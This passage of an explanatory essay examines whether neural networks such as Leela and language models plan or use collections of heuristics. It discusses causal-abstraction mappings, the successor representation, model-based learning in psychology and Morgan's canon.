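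McCracken and colleagues compare this kind of relation to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connected points. Programmers can write breadth-first search with different data structures, and the resulting machine code can look very different even though the algorithm is the same.

Two descriptions of the same computation can both be true only if they imply the same results when an experimenter intervenes. Changing one rule in a bag of heuristics leaves the others unchanged, whereas changing an early result in a planner changes what the later parts compute from it. A computation can therefore involve both heuristics and planning, but it cannot be both a *bag* of heuristics and a planner. The LessWrong hypothesis avoids this conflict because its heuristics can feed into one another, so they are not an unordered set despite the name "bag".

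The hypothesis's author acknowledges that this flexibility makes the hypothesis compatible with nearly anything a network might do. Only the claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics could turn out to be false. The author guesses that a network may use between a thousand and a million heuristics on one input, and would count a list of them as a partial success. But such a list might not help predict how the network would respond to a different input, so even an accurate list could leave open whether the network plans.

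### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction depends on how researchers map an algorithm's variables to a network's activity. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof's most important other assumptions are that the activity in each layer is different for every input and that, for any given output, each layer has some pattern of activity that can produce it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

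A network that chooses chess moves from stored patterns can still match a planning algorithm if the mapping between them does the planning. Suppose a researcher proposes that such a network computes Black's forced reply. Because each layer's activity is different for every board, a complicated mapping can reconstruct the board from the activity, work out the reply and label the activity with it. When the researcher changes the reply, the mapping can also work out which move a planner would now choose and insert activity that makes the network choose it, so every prediction comes true.

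The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but the experiments include some. In one task, a text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer network as the mapping and tested a Pythia model with 410 million weights. The algorithm predicted the results of interventions almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the weights were random, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. They also found good matches for two smaller models that never learned the task.

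One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In these experiments, they can rotate or reflect a layer's activity but can't run an algorithm on it. With a linear mapping, the match improved during training much as the model's own performance did. However, the mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction to linear mappings intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation limits mappings further by not allowing them to amplify a signal.

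A linear mapping could also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly.

Testing the mapping on new cases is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that the complicated mapping did badly on names that were not in the examples used to fit it. If it had found a variable the model really used for all names, it should have worked on the new ones too. They agree that this kind of generalisation should play a crucial role.

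Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because such a mapping lets an experimenter control the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation of the network. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training. A mapping helps with this only if it follows how the network encodes information, and Geiger and colleagues expect simple, general algorithms to be the most useful. On this view, a pattern-matching chess network might "implement" planning under a contrived mapping that doesn't help anyone predict its next move.

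*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can match perfectly under corresponding interventions even when it is unclear where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter definition of a match requires a separate group of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm.

These problems affect much of the evidence about planning less than the theorem might suggest. Jenner and colleagues swapped the whole state of a square in Leela, which requires no fitted mapping, and the Sokoban studies used linear probes. Researchers can still answer the question despite the theorem, but they have to say in advance which mappings they will accept, as well as what they mean by a heuristic.

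### Between stored answers and planning

Even with fixed definitions, some designs are neither a bag of heuristics nor a planner. A system can learn its responses from the results of earlier planning. Programs compute chess endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, and Leela learned to reproduce the results of a search. Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters do all the thinking. Unlike him, Leela also plays well in positions that the search never examined. It could do this by using general patterns or by carrying out part of the search itself, and the training method alone doesn't show which.

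The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a different kind of intermediate case, because it can adjust to a moved goal but not to a closed door. If P contains the probabilities of moving from each position to each other position in one step, the stored table of expected visits is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the present position, P² covers two steps ahead, and so on. A system can learn M without calculating this sum. After each move from x to x′, it updates its stored value for every position y:

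M(x, y) ← M(x, y) + α[1(x = y) + γM(x′, y) − M(x, y)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1(x = y) is 1 if x and y are the same position and 0 otherwise. Each update uses only one step and what the system has already stored about the next position.

Suppose a player always walks along a corridor from A to B to C, and γ is 0.9. The stored values for A are 1 for A itself, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. If C has a reward of 1, A is worth 0.81. If the reward moves to B, the value of A immediately changes to 0.9. The system uses information about later positions but doesn't work out the steps when it chooses, so this is look-ahead without planning.

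The successor representation also shows how a probe could mislead. Since P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, an observer who has M can calculate every one-step transition. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover all of these transitions from a system that never uses them individually.

A system can also plan for a few steps and then rely on a stored estimate. If V₀(x) is the stored estimate for position x, looking k steps ahead gives

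Vₖ(x) = maxₐ [R(x, a) + γ · Vₖ₋₁(T(x, a))]

With k = 0, the system uses only what it has stored, and as k grows, it works out more for itself. Classical chess programs choose moves this way. The difference between heuristics and planning is again one of degree, but unlike description length, k measures how much the system calculates when it chooses.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between *model-free* choices, which repeat whatever led to a reward, and *model-based* choices, which use knowledge of consequences. In a common two-stage experiment, each first choice usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to the other. When a rare transition is followed by a reward, a purely model-free learner tends to repeat the first choice, while a model-based learner switches to the choice that more often leads to the rewarding second stage. People typically show some of both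 patterns, which many researchers interpreted as a mixture of two systems.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like model-based learners. They also showed that a model-based learner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free. In the same year, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued that these two labels combine several differences that need not go together. Similarly, a network that reroutes after some changes to a maze but not others may have both a planner and a set of heuristics, or only a planner with a faulty map.

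### Which explanation is simpler?

When the evidence fits both explanations, the bag of heuristics may seem preferable because it attributes less sophisticated abilities to the network. Animal psychologists have long argued about a similar preference. In 1894, Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that an animal's action should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. If the same rule applied to networks, heuristics would be the default explanation, and researchers would need evidence that heuristics could not explain before concluding that a network plans.

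Morgan recognised that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour might be that it reasons as people do, and he did not base the canon on simplicity. More recent critics, including the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, object that the canon guards against crediting animals with too much but not with too little. They recommend accepting whichever explanation the evidence supports and leaving the question open if it supports neither.

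Thousands of simple rules are not obviously simpler than one planner. In 1959, the psychologist Neal Miller counted the links needed to explain the behaviour of thirsty rats. Three treatments, such as withholding water or giving dry food, each affect three measures, such as how much the rat drinks. Explaining every effect separately takes nine links. If all the treatments affect thirst, and thirst affects all the measures, six links are enough. With ten treatments and ten measures, the difference is 100 links against 20. Similarly, a chess network that represents "a rook can mate on h4" once can use that representation in many decisions. With direct associations, it would need a separate link from each relevant pattern to each move the pattern favours.

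The number of links still doesn't show which mechanism training is more likely to produce. Each heuristic can reduce errors by itself, so training can add heuristics one at a time. A planner's parts may be of little use until most are in place, which gives heuristics an advantage early on. But Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn and generalise in line with principles of compression. They also mention networks in which general algorithms gradually replace memorised solutions, as in the small network that learned to add modulo 113. Neither tendency is strong enough to establish which mechanism a particular network uses.
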